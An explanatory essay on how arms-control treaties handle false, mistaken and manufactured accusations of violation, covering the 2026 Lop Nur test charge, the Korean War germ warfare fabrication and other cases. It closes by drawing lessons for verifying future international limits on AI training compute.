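# False Accusations of Treaty Violation in Arms Control, and What They Mean for Limits on AI Compute

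## What a compliance accusation is, and how treaties deal with one

A compliance accusation is a state's public or formal charge that another state is breaking a treaty. Governments have made such charges over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades. Some were true, some were honest errors, and in some cases the accusing government knew the charge was false or did not care whether it was. The accused state has to answer even a false charge, and whether anyone can settle the matter depends largely on the treaty's procedures for checking facts. Any future agreement to limit the computing power that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty in settling accusations.

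### A disputed charge from 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it. The test allegedly took place at Lop Nur, China's old test site in the north-west. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the announcement just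 before he made the charge. This gives some support to the spokesman's claim about US motives, but it doesn't show that the charge is false.

There is little physical evidence for the charge. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can identify nuclear explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the alleged time. Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) added that the sensors had picked up two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart. Both were so far below the 500-tonne level that nobody could judge their cause with confidence from those data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal with features that fit an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern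 when only one good station records them. According to Liang, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, takes the accusation more seriously. A blast in an underground cavern that made the cavern collapse seconds later would be expected to produce two pulses. A cavern also muffles a blast by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so the State Department's estimate of 10 tons would imply a real yield of at least 200 to 400 tons, more than the experiments that the treaty allows would produce. This calculation assumes that the explosion took place in a cavern, which is disputed, and Rombach himself calls the evidence inconclusive. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the first CTBTO statement to refute the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). That statement doesn't settle the question either, because the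 CTBTO's network reliably identifies only explosions above 500 tonnes and cannot rule out smaller ones.

### What a state promises, and how others check

A state party is a state bound by a given treaty. A state usually becomes one by signing the treaty, which announces an intention, and later ratifying it, which makes the promise binding once the treaty is in force. The CTBT has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but it will enter into force only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. Nine have not, including China and the United States, so neither the accuser nor the accused in the Lop Nur dispute is bound as a party to the CTBT. Rombach bases their obligation on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that has signed a treaty must not undermine its object and purpose.

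Whether a state is complying with a treaty depends on exactly what it promised. The CTBT sets no minimum size for a forbidden explosion. The United States reads it as banning any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small, while allowing experiments that stay below that point. Even if it were certain that China set off a charge under Lop Nur in 2020, judging whether it broke the treaty would require knowing what kind of charge it was. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is even harder to apply, because it lets its parties keep dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective work. The same freezer of samples can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose and the quantity. A compliance accusation therefore involves a claim about the facts and a claim about the rule, and either can be wrong.

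Verification is how parties check that a treaty is being kept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. No method gives certainty, and the common ones fail in different ways.

The cheapest is the declaration, a state's own report of what it holds and where. A declaration proves little by itself because the state under suspicion writes it, but it commits the state to an account that others can compare with what they find. According to the yearbook of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), international chemical weapons experts still had 20 unresolved issues at the end of 2022 with the declaration that Syria had first submitted years earlier.

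States also watch one another with their own satellites, seismic sensors and intelligence services. They need nobody's permission to do this, and Rombach notes that national systems often outperform the CTBTO's network. But the state holding the evidence decides how much to release. The United States could probably do more to settle the Lop Nur question by publishing what it has, but that would risk exposing its sources, so other governments can only partly check its accusation. Commercial satellite images put some evidence in public view, but they have not settled the question either. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported no signature of a seismic event at the site. Other analysts have documented new roads, tunnels and explosives stores there between 2020 and 2024, but similar building work is visible at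 the American site in Nevada and the Russian one on Novaya Zemlya.

On-site inspection gives the most direct evidence, since inspectors can count objects, take samples and question staff, but it depends on the state letting them in. UNODA reports that Syria repeatedly refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the team examining its declaration, despite a legal duty to allow "immediate and unfettered access". Where no treaty gives a right of access, visits depend on invitation. The Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to the Nevada site, and China and Russia declined. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that China itself raised the idea of mutual visits this year. The host of such a visit can choose what to show and can cancel it, whereas an inspectorate is a standing international body with the staff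 and the legal right to check facts on site.

### Four treaty systems

The BWC has no inspectorate. Its parties send in yearly reports meant to build confidence. UNODA counted a record 98 of these reports in 2022, and the treaty had 184 parties at the end of that year. A party with a suspicion can request a formal consultative meeting under Article V, but parties had held only two by the end of 2022. The first, in 1997, came after Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop pests, and the second, in 2022, was over Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine. Neither produced agreement, according to Think Global Health, a magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations.

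The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts on site with measurements, seals and cameras.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 parties, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its staff monitored the destruction of declared stockpiles, and they also inspect ordinary chemical plants. In 2022 they carried out 160 of 180 planned industry inspections.

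Of the 337 monitoring facilities planned under the CTBT, 307 are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which could settle a case like Lop Nur, but parties cannot use them until the treaty enters into force.

The UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons partly fills the gap in the BWC. He may investigate when a member state brings a case to him, drawing on a roster of experts and laboratories that governments supply. His mandate covers only use, so it does not extend to a charge that a laboratory is secretly developing a weapon.

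### Who may judge a breach

Any government may reach its own conclusion about a rival and publish it, as the US State Department does in regular compliance reports. In its August 2019 report, the department said China had "probably" carried out nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not find a violation. A judgement with authority beyond the accuser's own has to come from an international body. Under the IAEA system, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors may find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The OPCW's members can also act by vote. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and no single state could veto the decision. The BWC has no such body. If consultation fails, a party can lodge a formal complaint with the Security Council under Article VI that another party is in breach.

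The Council is poorly suited to this job. Five of its fifteen members are permanent, namely China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a decision on substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. A substantive draft with fourteen votes in favour therefore fails if Russia or the United States votes against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. The Charter requires the parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but members have seldom enforced this rule.

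A permanent member can thus stop the Council from finding that it or a friendly state committed a breach, or from declaring one of its own accusations baseless. It cannot force an inquiry alone, because it needs eight other votes. In October 2022 Russia lodged the first Article VI complaint in the BWC's history, and the Council did not adopt the draft resolution that followed. Charges between major powers usually end without a verdict, and each side can describe that outcome as it likes. In the Lop Nur case, both the accuser and the accused hold a veto.

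An unresolved dispute of this kind can also delay a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Rombach writes that allegations of cheating and mutual distrust kept the agreement from taking effect until 1990, and that each country conducted some 300 more underground tests in the meantime. The treaty depended on a number, the yield of each test, that the other side had to estimate from far away, and proposals to limit AI compute also depend on a number.

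### Compute, and proposals to limit it

Compute is the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, used to train or run an AI model. In a training run, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Today that takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The total compute is easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) for 100 days perform roughly 9 × 10^25 operations. Twenty thousand such chips reach the same total in 50 days, so the size of a run cannot be worked out from the size of the data centre alone.

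A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the compute for one training run. It differs from the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations but does not forbid building them.

Scher and Thiergart, two researchers who write about how the United States and China could check each other, note that a growing number of experts think advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Governments that come to share that fear may want to slow development, and a cap on compute is a convenient way to do it. Compute sometimes serves as a proxy for how risky a model is, and it depends on physical chips from a narrow supply chain, which inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart would prefer a rule requiring developers to show that a system is safe, but they use a compute threshold because the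 science of AI safety cannot yet support that rule. Compute also becomes a weaker proxy over time, since better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of calculation. A cap would therefore need regular revision, and every revision would reopen the argument over what compliance means.

The case for an international agreement is that a country that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between the two countries. Scher and Thiergart think it is feasible to verify many such agreements, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored, but most of the technical methods would first need years of development.

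A conditional halt is a different kind of promise, in which developers or states agree to stop at a set point and continue only when a stated condition is met. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, describes a proposal of this type by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. A capability limit is closer to the danger than a count of operations, but two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the limit. Fauchet wants a global agreement but leaves open how to measure the limits and who should monitor them.

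As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement to limit compute appears to exist. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Later that month, the US and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Six American companies then signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

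Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a general agreement to establish guardrails. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the one specific point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training in its account of his remarks, but it does mention that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips that same week. Such export controls restrict China's compute, but the United States imposes them alone. China has promised nothing under them, so a Chinese company that evades them violates American rules but doesn't breach a treaty.

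## How to tell a manufactured accusation from a mistaken one

In its reply to the Lop Nur charge, China claimed both that there had been no nuclear explosion and that Washington had an ulterior motive for alleging one. Each claim needs its own evidence, because American officials could honestly suspect China even if it were innocent.

### Two questions, four cases

An accusation of noncompliance is manufactured if the accuser knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. Classifying an accusation therefore requires asking whether it is true and whether the accuser believes it.

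| | The maker believes the charge | The maker disbelieves it or does not care |
|---|---|---|
| **The charge is true** | Correct accusation | Manufactured accusation that happens to be right |
| **The charge is false** | Mistaken accusation | Manufactured accusation of the usual kind |

A manufactured accusation can still be true. Suppose that in 1975 a government with no knowledge of Soviet laboratories had forged papers about a secret Soviet germ weapons programme. The Soviet Union was running one, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The forged papers would have been worthless as evidence, but exposing them would not have shown that the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty.

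Belief is also different from motive. A government may sincerely believe a charge, withhold it for years and then publish it in the week when it does most damage. The timing is political, but the charge is sincere, so it falls in the left-hand column. The phrase "does not care" covers officials who never ask whether a charge is true, because the answer would not change what they say. The practical test is how the accuser responded, or would have responded, to contrary evidence.

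A state's soldiers, scientists and ministers may believe different things. Whether an accusation is manufactured or mistaken depends on what the officials who decide to make it, and to keep making it, believe. A mistaken accusation becomes a manufactured one when those officials learn that it is false and repeat it anyway. Something like this may have happened in Korea in early 1952.

### The Korean War germ warfare charges

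Leitenberg's *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* gives the fullest account of the affair. On 8 May 1951, eleven months into the war, North Korea's foreign minister cabled the president of the UN Security Council that American forces had spread smallpox in the North the previous winter. North Korean statements continued into July and then stopped for the rest of the year. The BWC did not exist yet, so the relevant treaty was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of biological weapons in war. The United States had signed it but did not ratify it until 1975, and neither China nor North Korea had signed.

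There was some truth behind the propaganda. Shiro Ishii was the Japanese general whose Unit 731 carried out germ warfare experiments in China, and after the Second World War the United States granted him immunity in exchange for his data. Crane (2022), in *Lessons from the First Time Russia Accused the United States of Biowarfare*, calls the bargain regrettable and says it provided the foundation for the later charges. Chinese officials who remembered Japanese germ attacks had some reason to suspect a government that had protected Ishii of germ warfare.

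The main campaign began on 22 February 1952, when the North Korean foreign minister charged that American aircraft were dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. On 8 March China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, said that 448 American aircraft had dropped such insects over north-east China within a single week. By the end of the month China's count for the region had reached 955 sorties. Soviet newspapers and radio gave a quarter of their coverage to the story between mid-March and mid-April. China and North Korea never claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germs or equipment to drop them.

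Wu Zhili, who ran the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea, wrote a memoir in 1997 that a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) relates his account, which starts on 29 January 1952, when a Chinese division reported about 80 insects, ticks and fleas in the snow among its trenches. Wu's laboratory could not isolate any dangerous bacteria from them, and his staff found nobody who had died suddenly or fallen suspiciously ill. A biological attack also seemed unlikely because severe winter was a poor season for spreading disease by insect, the American trenches were sometimes only ten metres away, and every Korean house already had fleas.

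Wu decided it was a false alarm. According to the memoir, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee then sent a telegram with the same conclusion, adding that the army could still use the scare to improve hygiene. Wu took his doubts to the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, who accused him of working for the Americans. After consulting his staff, Peng let Wu keep his job and told him to set up a disease prevention office.

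From then on, Wu helped produce the evidence. One of his assistants made a five-day trip to bring back two tubes of plague culture from the Chinese city of Shenyang. A lieutenant refused to lie to foreign visitors about where he had found some fleas, because Chairman Mao had taught him not to lie, and Wu had to persuade him to do it. Wu wrote that throughout 1952 his own staff found no plague, no cholera and nobody made ill by germ warfare.

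Leitenberg argues that any honest alarm can have lasted only about a week, from the first report until Wu briefed Peng. It may have been even shorter. North Korean peasants told doctors at a Hungarian field hospital that Chinese soldiers had put the packets of insects in the snow. Nobody has established who gave that order or when. If it came before 29 January, the accusation was manufactured from the start, and Wu was among the first people the organisers fooled.

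#### The investigators and the airmen

On 4 March 1952, the United States asked for an outside inquiry through the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross proposed a team of three Swiss, two Indians and a Pakistani. It wrote to China and North Korea several times, received no direct answer, and on 30 April gave up. The two governments also turned down the World Health Organization. Beijing said such visitors would only collect intelligence on how well the germ weapons had worked.

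China and North Korea admitted two groups, both from organisations that the Soviet Union controlled. A team of lawyers reached North Korea on 5 March, less than two weeks after the main campaign began, and issued its first report on 31 March. The team accepted 22 alleged incidents as germ warfare. The International Scientific Commission, led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham, stayed from late June to the end of August and published 669 pages. It accepted 50 incidents, while Chinese media and officials had reported more than 1,100. Neither group did any field investigation. When asked what proof he had that the plague samples came from a swarm of voles, as his hosts had told him, Needham replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

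The commission's only bacteriologist was a Soviet member, Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, who had been the chief medical expert at the Soviet trial of Ishii's subordinates in 1949. He knew in detail how Japan had dropped infected insects on China, and the commission reported American devices of the same or very similar kinds. On 24 June, the day after the commission's visit began, Mao cabled Stalin to ask for four more Soviet specialists to help "in preparing the report of the International Committee". A Russian state archive published this cable in 2010.

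The accusers also had confessions. In May 1952 Radio Peking and *Pravda* ran excerpts from statements by two captured American airmen, John Quinn and Kenneth Enoch, who said they had dropped germ bombs on behalf of the "warmongers of Wall Street". Crane puts the eventual number of flyers who confessed at up to 38, and Leitenberg puts it at about 25. All of them withdrew their statements after they came home, and those who landed in San Francisco in September 1953 described torture and threats of death. The retractions carry limited weight, because the men's own military could now punish them for helping the enemy. The contents of the confessions are more useful evidence, because some captured ground troops had "admitted" to firing germ-filled artillery shells, which the United States did not have then or for many years afterwards.

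#### Two vetoes in July 1952

In June 1952 the dispute reached the Security Council. Yakov Malik, the Soviet delegate, proposed a call for all states to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which would have embarrassed the Americans. Two days later, on 20 June, the United States proposed an investigation. According to the UN Security Council's *Question of Request for Investigation of Alleged Bacteriological Warfare* (1952), the Red Cross would pick scientists of international reputation, enter and move freely wherever it needed to, and report back to the Council. Malik vetoed the draft on 3 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. The ten other members had voted for it.

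The United States then introduced a second draft, which asked the Council to conclude from the refusal of an impartial inquiry that the charges "must be presumed to be without substance and false". The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1952) for 9 July give the vote as nine in favour, the Soviet Union against and Pakistan abstaining. The Soviet vote, the country's fiftieth veto, defeated the draft. The British delegate, Gladwyn Jebb, conceded in the debate that nobody could offer "absolute proof" of falsity without an on-site investigation. He also noted that the Soviet Union had rejected the Red Cross and the World Health Organization as investigators without suggesting an alternative, although the International Court of Justice, for example, could have named a commission.

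Crane reports that John Hickerson, a US assistant secretary of state, prepared both draft resolutions in advance, expecting the Soviet Union to veto them and look insincere. His tactics were as political as Malik's, but a Soviet vote in favour would have sent real inspectors to the sites. In April 1953 the UN General Assembly approved a commission from Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan, Sweden and Uruguay by 51 votes to 5, but China and North Korea refused to help it and it never began work.

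#### The Soviet documents

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within weeks, two of his possible successors, Lavrenti Beria and Nikita Khrushchev, were fighting partly over who had been responsible for the germ warfare story. Twelve Soviet documents on the matter became known in January 1998. In one, a message to Mao dated 2 May 1953, the Soviet government said that it had been misled and that the accusations "were fictitious".

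Other papers in the set describe the staging. Before the investigators came, Soviet advisers and North Korean staff prepared "false areas of exposure" with cholera bacteria taken from corpses in China. They also set off explosions nearby to hurry the visitors along. Soviet advisers had reported to the Soviet General Staff in March 1952 that they had found no outbreaks of plague or cholera in China and no germ weapons.

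The claim that Moscow had been misled cannot be true of the Soviet government as a whole. Pak Chang-ok, a senior North Korean official, expressed surprise in 1953 and said his side had assumed "everything was known in Moscow". Stalin's own belief is less clear. Wu recalled that a Soviet officer called in early 1952 to say Stalin was asking whether germ warfare was really happening, but Stalin's cable to Mao of 23 February treated the attacks as real. Whatever he believed, his government kept up the campaign after its own advisers had found no support for it, which makes the charge manufactured under the definition used here.

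### The case that the charges were true

Chinese and North Korean official sources still maintain the accusation, and a few Western writers defend it, including Thomas Powell, whose father, an American editor in Shanghai, was indicted for sedition after he printed the accusation. Powell relies heavily on a 1998 book by two historians in Canada, Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman. He argues first that the United States had the means. The American laboratory at Fort Detrick produced a first batch of 5,000 anthrax bomblets in 1944, the United States had obtained Ishii's research, and spending on germ weapons rose sharply after 1950. A classified Air Force history distinguished a full capability from a smaller one suited to covert or experimental use. Powell thinks a small, rushed and secret campaign in 1952 would explain both the insects and the lack of mass casualties.

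Much of that is correct about American preparations, and it shows that the charge was not absurd on its face. But the United States did not have the same means in 1952 as in 1944. According to Leitenberg, it made no biological munitions between 1945 and the end of 1951. The first new one carried wheat rust, for use against Soviet crops, and a weapon against people was not ready until late 1954. The theory of a small covert trial also falls far short of what China alleged, which was 955 sorties in about a month.

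Powell's second argument is a statistical reply to a critic, who had objected that witnesses never saw the insects fall and only inferred the cause when they found insects the morning after a flight. Powell answers that one coincidence might mean little, but many could hardly be chance. This would be a good argument if planes and insects had both been rare and people had always searched equally hard. But American planes were bombing North Korea constantly, and the authorities had set soldiers and civilians to hunting for insects. Three Canadian scientists who reviewed the claims in 1952 attributed the supposedly new species to a collecting effort that was probably unprecedented. With that many searchers and flights, people would often find insects after a plane had passed.

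Powell also points to five incidents in which the scientific commission found that its own strict requirements for physical evidence, autopsies and witnesses had been met. All five findings depend on samples and laboratory work that the accusing governments supplied, so they are reliable only if those governments were honest. In 2002, in a check that did not depend on their honesty, American and Chinese researchers analysed about 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections. Some were labelled as coming from the American attacks, but every sample was a native Chinese strain.

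The most serious objections concern the Soviet documents. Powell calls them probable forgeries because they are typed copies of handwritten copies, with no record tracing them to the archive. In 2008 Qu Aiguo, a Chinese military historian, added that Russia had never confirmed them and that they came out of a power struggle. Copies are weaker evidence than originals. Beria also had a strong motive to blame the fraud on Khrushchev's protégés, so the documents are a poor guide to who was responsible.

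Since then, however, other evidence has emerged that does not depend on those copies. In 2010 the Russian archive published the full text of Mao's first cable to Stalin, of which the 1998 set had only a fragment. Two records that came out of a Russian archive in 2016 list the germ warfare allegations among the Soviet leadership's business for 24 April 1953, as the disputed papers had implied. Neither find directly proves fabrication, but Wu's memoir describes it, and he had no stake in Beria's quarrel. Wu was recalling events in old age and made errors, such as claiming that China dropped the matter after 1953, but he was admitting to something that reflected badly on him.

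Powell reports that his father searched thousands of pages of US government records and never found a document showing germ attacks on Korea or China. Powell attributes this to secrecy. That is possible, but if secrecy can explain any missing document, no search could count against the charge. On current evidence, the charges were false, and the people directing them knew it by late February 1952 at the latest. It is still unclear whether the idea began in Beijing, Pyongyang or Moscow.

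### Cuba and the crop pest

Cuba's 1997 charge against the United States also involved insects, but Cuba handled it differently. On 21 October 1996 an American aircraft crossed the island on an authorised flight, and the crew of a Cuban airliner flying below saw a mist coming from it. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that ruins vegetable crops. The infestation was real and spread quickly. Cuba sent the United States a note of complaint on 26 December.

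Washington replied in February that the pilot had released smoke to show his position to the Cuban aircraft. Cuba then informed the UN and asked the Food and Agriculture Organization for help against the pest, and at the end of June it requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the BWC. When the parties met that August, Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate, the United States opposed one, and the meeting did not create it. Twelve governments sent comments over the following weeks. In December the British chairman reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and the passage of time.

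Cuba never produced proof that the insects came from the aircraft, and a gap of two months between a flight and an infestation is weak evidence that one caused the other. But Cuba limited its accusation to one incident, went first to the state it suspected, and asked for an inquiry that might have proved it wrong. It also dropped the matter when the procedure ended, although it could have gone on to the Security Council or asked the Secretary-General to investigate. The accusation was most likely mistaken rather than manufactured, made by a government that had reason to distrust the United States after the CIA's sabotage campaigns of the 1960s. The charge remains formally unsettled, and the United States made it harder to settle by opposing the investigation.

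### Yellow rain and Iraq

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill, and the Reagan administration blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. The physical evidence was a single sample of leaf and stem in which an American laboratory had reported fungal poisons.

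The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. The grains had lost their protein, as pollen does when bees digest it. In 1984 Meselson's team went to Thailand and watched honeybees produce showers of yellow droppings. British government chemists found no toxins in their own samples. The countries concerned refused access to a UN expert group, which reached no firm conclusion.

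Haig's charge was almost certainly false, but there is little sign that he doubted it. Refugees had reported attacks, and the United States supported the UN inquiry, so the accusation began as a mistake. Washington has never withdrawn it, even though its main physical evidence collapsed in the 1980s. Officials who keep repeating a charge without looking at the contrary findings have stopped caring whether it is true, which meets the definition of a manufactured accusation even if the charge began honestly.

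The American case against Iraq in 2003 is harder to classify as manufactured or mistaken because it contained many charges. The general claim, that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons in breach of Security Council resolutions, was false. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. But most Western intelligence services believed the claim, and Iraq's years of obstruction gave them some reason to.

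Several of the specific claims had much weaker support. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that his case rested on "solid intelligence". His account of mobile germ laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector whom American intelligence had not questioned directly and who later admitted lying. Officials also presented a shipment of aluminium tubes as parts for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets. According to British minutes from July 2002, leaked in 2005, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington with the impression that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

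A single verdict on a bundle of claims like this would mislead. The general charge was mistaken, but some of the particular claims were close to manufactured, because they came from people who had grounds for doubt and did not pass the doubt on.

### Krasnoyarsk and the missile treaty

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a defence of its interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

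The charge was convenient for the Reagan administration, which had just announced a missile defence programme that the treaty would restrict. Opponents of the treaty cited the radar for years as proof that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. But American diplomats also raised the matter in the treaty's private consultative commission, and the charge stayed the same. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it. Anyone who had dismissed the charge because of who gained from it would have been wrong for six years. The charge was also easier to check because the breach depended mostly on the building's location and direction, which were visible from space, rather than on its purpose.

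Russia's counter-charges under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty fall between manufactured and mistaken accusations. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaching the treaty through the target missiles it used in missile defence tests, its armed drones, and a missile defence site in Romania whose launchers resembled those that fired Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships.

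All of this equipment existed, and the dispute was over whether the treaty banned it. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift, which, read literally, covers an armed drone. The United States answered that a drone returns to base and is a platform for weapons. It also said that nobody had ever tested the version of the launcher in Romania with a cruise missile. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, though the Pentagon said the configuration was different.

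The timing of the Russian counter-charges suggests deflection, and Moscow did not acknowledge the missile Washington was complaining about until late 2017. A government trying to change the subject can still raise an arguable legal point, though. The evidence supports calling these charges opportunistic, but it does not show that Russian officials disbelieved them, and at least the point about launchers deserved an answer on its merits.

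### Signs of bad faith

These cases suggest four signs of a manufactured accusation that outsiders can look for during a dispute. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so it is evidence but not proof.

A state that believes a rival is breaking a treaty normally wants the rival to stop, and the easiest way to achieve that is to complain privately. Cuba complained within eight days of finding the pest, and the United States took the Siberian radar to the treaty commission. China and North Korea went to the world's press, although their delegates were already meeting American officers in truce talks. A state in immediate danger may reasonably skip the private complaint. A state may also use the treaty's procedures for show, as several governments thought Russia did at the 2022 meeting on Ukraine's laboratories.

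A better sign of a manufactured accusation is that the accuser adds new charges once the old ones have been answered, provided that one can tell this from the ordinary growth of a case. An honest accuser who finds more evidence still defends or withdraws the earlier charges. The accusers in the Korean War went on to new charges without doing either. The smallpox charge of May 1951 was absent from the scientific commission's 1952 report, which listed plague, cholera, anthrax, encephalitis and meningitis. Meanwhile Soviet newspapers blamed the United States for foot-and-mouth disease in Canada and locusts in the Near East. The American silence over yellow rain is a related fault, because the charge had been answered and nobody withdrew it.

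The strongest sign of a manufactured accusation is the accuser's refusal of a neutral inquiry. An accuser who claims to be the victim has the evidence on its own territory and should want others to see it. Beijing's fear of spies was understandable in wartime, and refusing one particular body proves little, but repeated refusals are stronger evidence. China and North Korea also rejected the World Health Organization and a five-nation UN commission, and China did not answer a private suggestion of an impartial inquiry from India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. In a milder example, the United States voted to send inspectors back to Iraq, then went to war in 2003 while their chief, Hans Blix, was asking for more months.

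The last sign of a manufactured accusation is that the conclusion was written before the investigation. The best proof of this is usually secret, as Mao's request for help with the commission's report was for 58 years. But some evidence is public from the start. The investigating body may draw all its members, witnesses and samples from the accuser's side, or its report may accept everything the hosts allege, and both were true of the lawyers who investigated in 1952.

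### Whether anyone can judge a motive

One objection is that nobody can observe a motive, so the distinction between mistaken and manufactured accusations is useless in practice. The Korean case partly supports this objection. The decisive evidence emerged only after 46 years, and only because the Soviet state had collapsed. During the dispute, Jebb could not prove that the charges were false, let alone that the accusers knew it.

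Still, courts infer intent from conduct every day, and governments can do the same with suitable caution, because beliefs affect conduct. People who think the enemy is spreading plague want to know what is in the samples, and they don't send an assistant to fetch plague from a laboratory. But the signs can't distinguish a liar from a zealot who is so certain that he sees no need for an inquiry. This often matters little, because both will ignore contrary evidence and the accused state will face the same conduct. It matters more when governments consider whether to keep negotiating, since a zealot might change his mind if the right evidence reached him.

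The other objection is that every accused state, guilty or not, has a reason to allege bad faith. The Soviet Union dismissed the American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years while the radar was in breach of the ABM Treaty. If an accuser's bad motives were enough to end the discussion, a violator could escape scrutiny by pointing to them, because rival powers always have such motives.

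A finding of bad faith should reduce the weight given to evidence that depends on the accuser's word, such as its witnesses and secret intelligence, but not to evidence that others can test. Had American officials behaved as badly over Krasnoyarsk as the Chinese government did over Korea, the radar would still have been somewhere the treaty did not allow. The second American resolution of July 1952 relied too heavily on the accusers' conduct, asking the Council to presume the Korean charges false because the accusers refused an inspection. That presumption was reasonable and turned out to be right, but it could not replace the inspection.

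Anyone who alleges bad faith should also point to specific acts that third parties can check, and should accept the same scrutiny of the accused. By that standard, China has not proven its claim that the Lop Nur charge is a pretext, because Washington's reluctance to publish its evidence fits an honest suspicion as well as a weak case.

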